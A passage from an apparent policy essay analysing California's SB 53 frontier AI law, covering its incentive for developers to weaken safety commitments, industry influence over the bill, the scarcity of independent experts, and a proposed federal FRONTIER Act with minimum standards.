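Like liability for deception, SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to ten outside tests and completes nine has violated SB 53, while a competitor that commits only to "appropriate" testing probably complies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. The company cited its competitors and the lack of national rules, so SB 53 may have had nothing to do with the change, but it did not prevent it.

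The law requires a developer to cover all ten topics and publicly justify any material change, so customers, journalists and rival developers can see which commitments it has weakened. This helps only if they care enough to react. Minimum requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act are better because they limit how far a company can weaken its commitments.

The other objection is that incumbents are writing the rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, found that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. The law requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest developers supply much of that consensus. The Accord's signatories have promised to set shared standards and suggested that their four layers might eventually become law.

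Established companies sometimes welcome regulation because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. With SB 53, whose heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, the more plausible worry is that established companies will keep the standard low for themselves.

There are also few independent experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a thirteen-author guide to implementing SB 53, defends the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, but they make it harder to find people who understand frontier models and have no stake in the companies that build them.

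The FRONTIER Act would address this by requiring verification organizations to prove their independence from the industry and by having the Commerce Department write the minimum standards. That would move the decision from the companies to an official whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. If that official set the minimum too low, California might no longer be able to require more.
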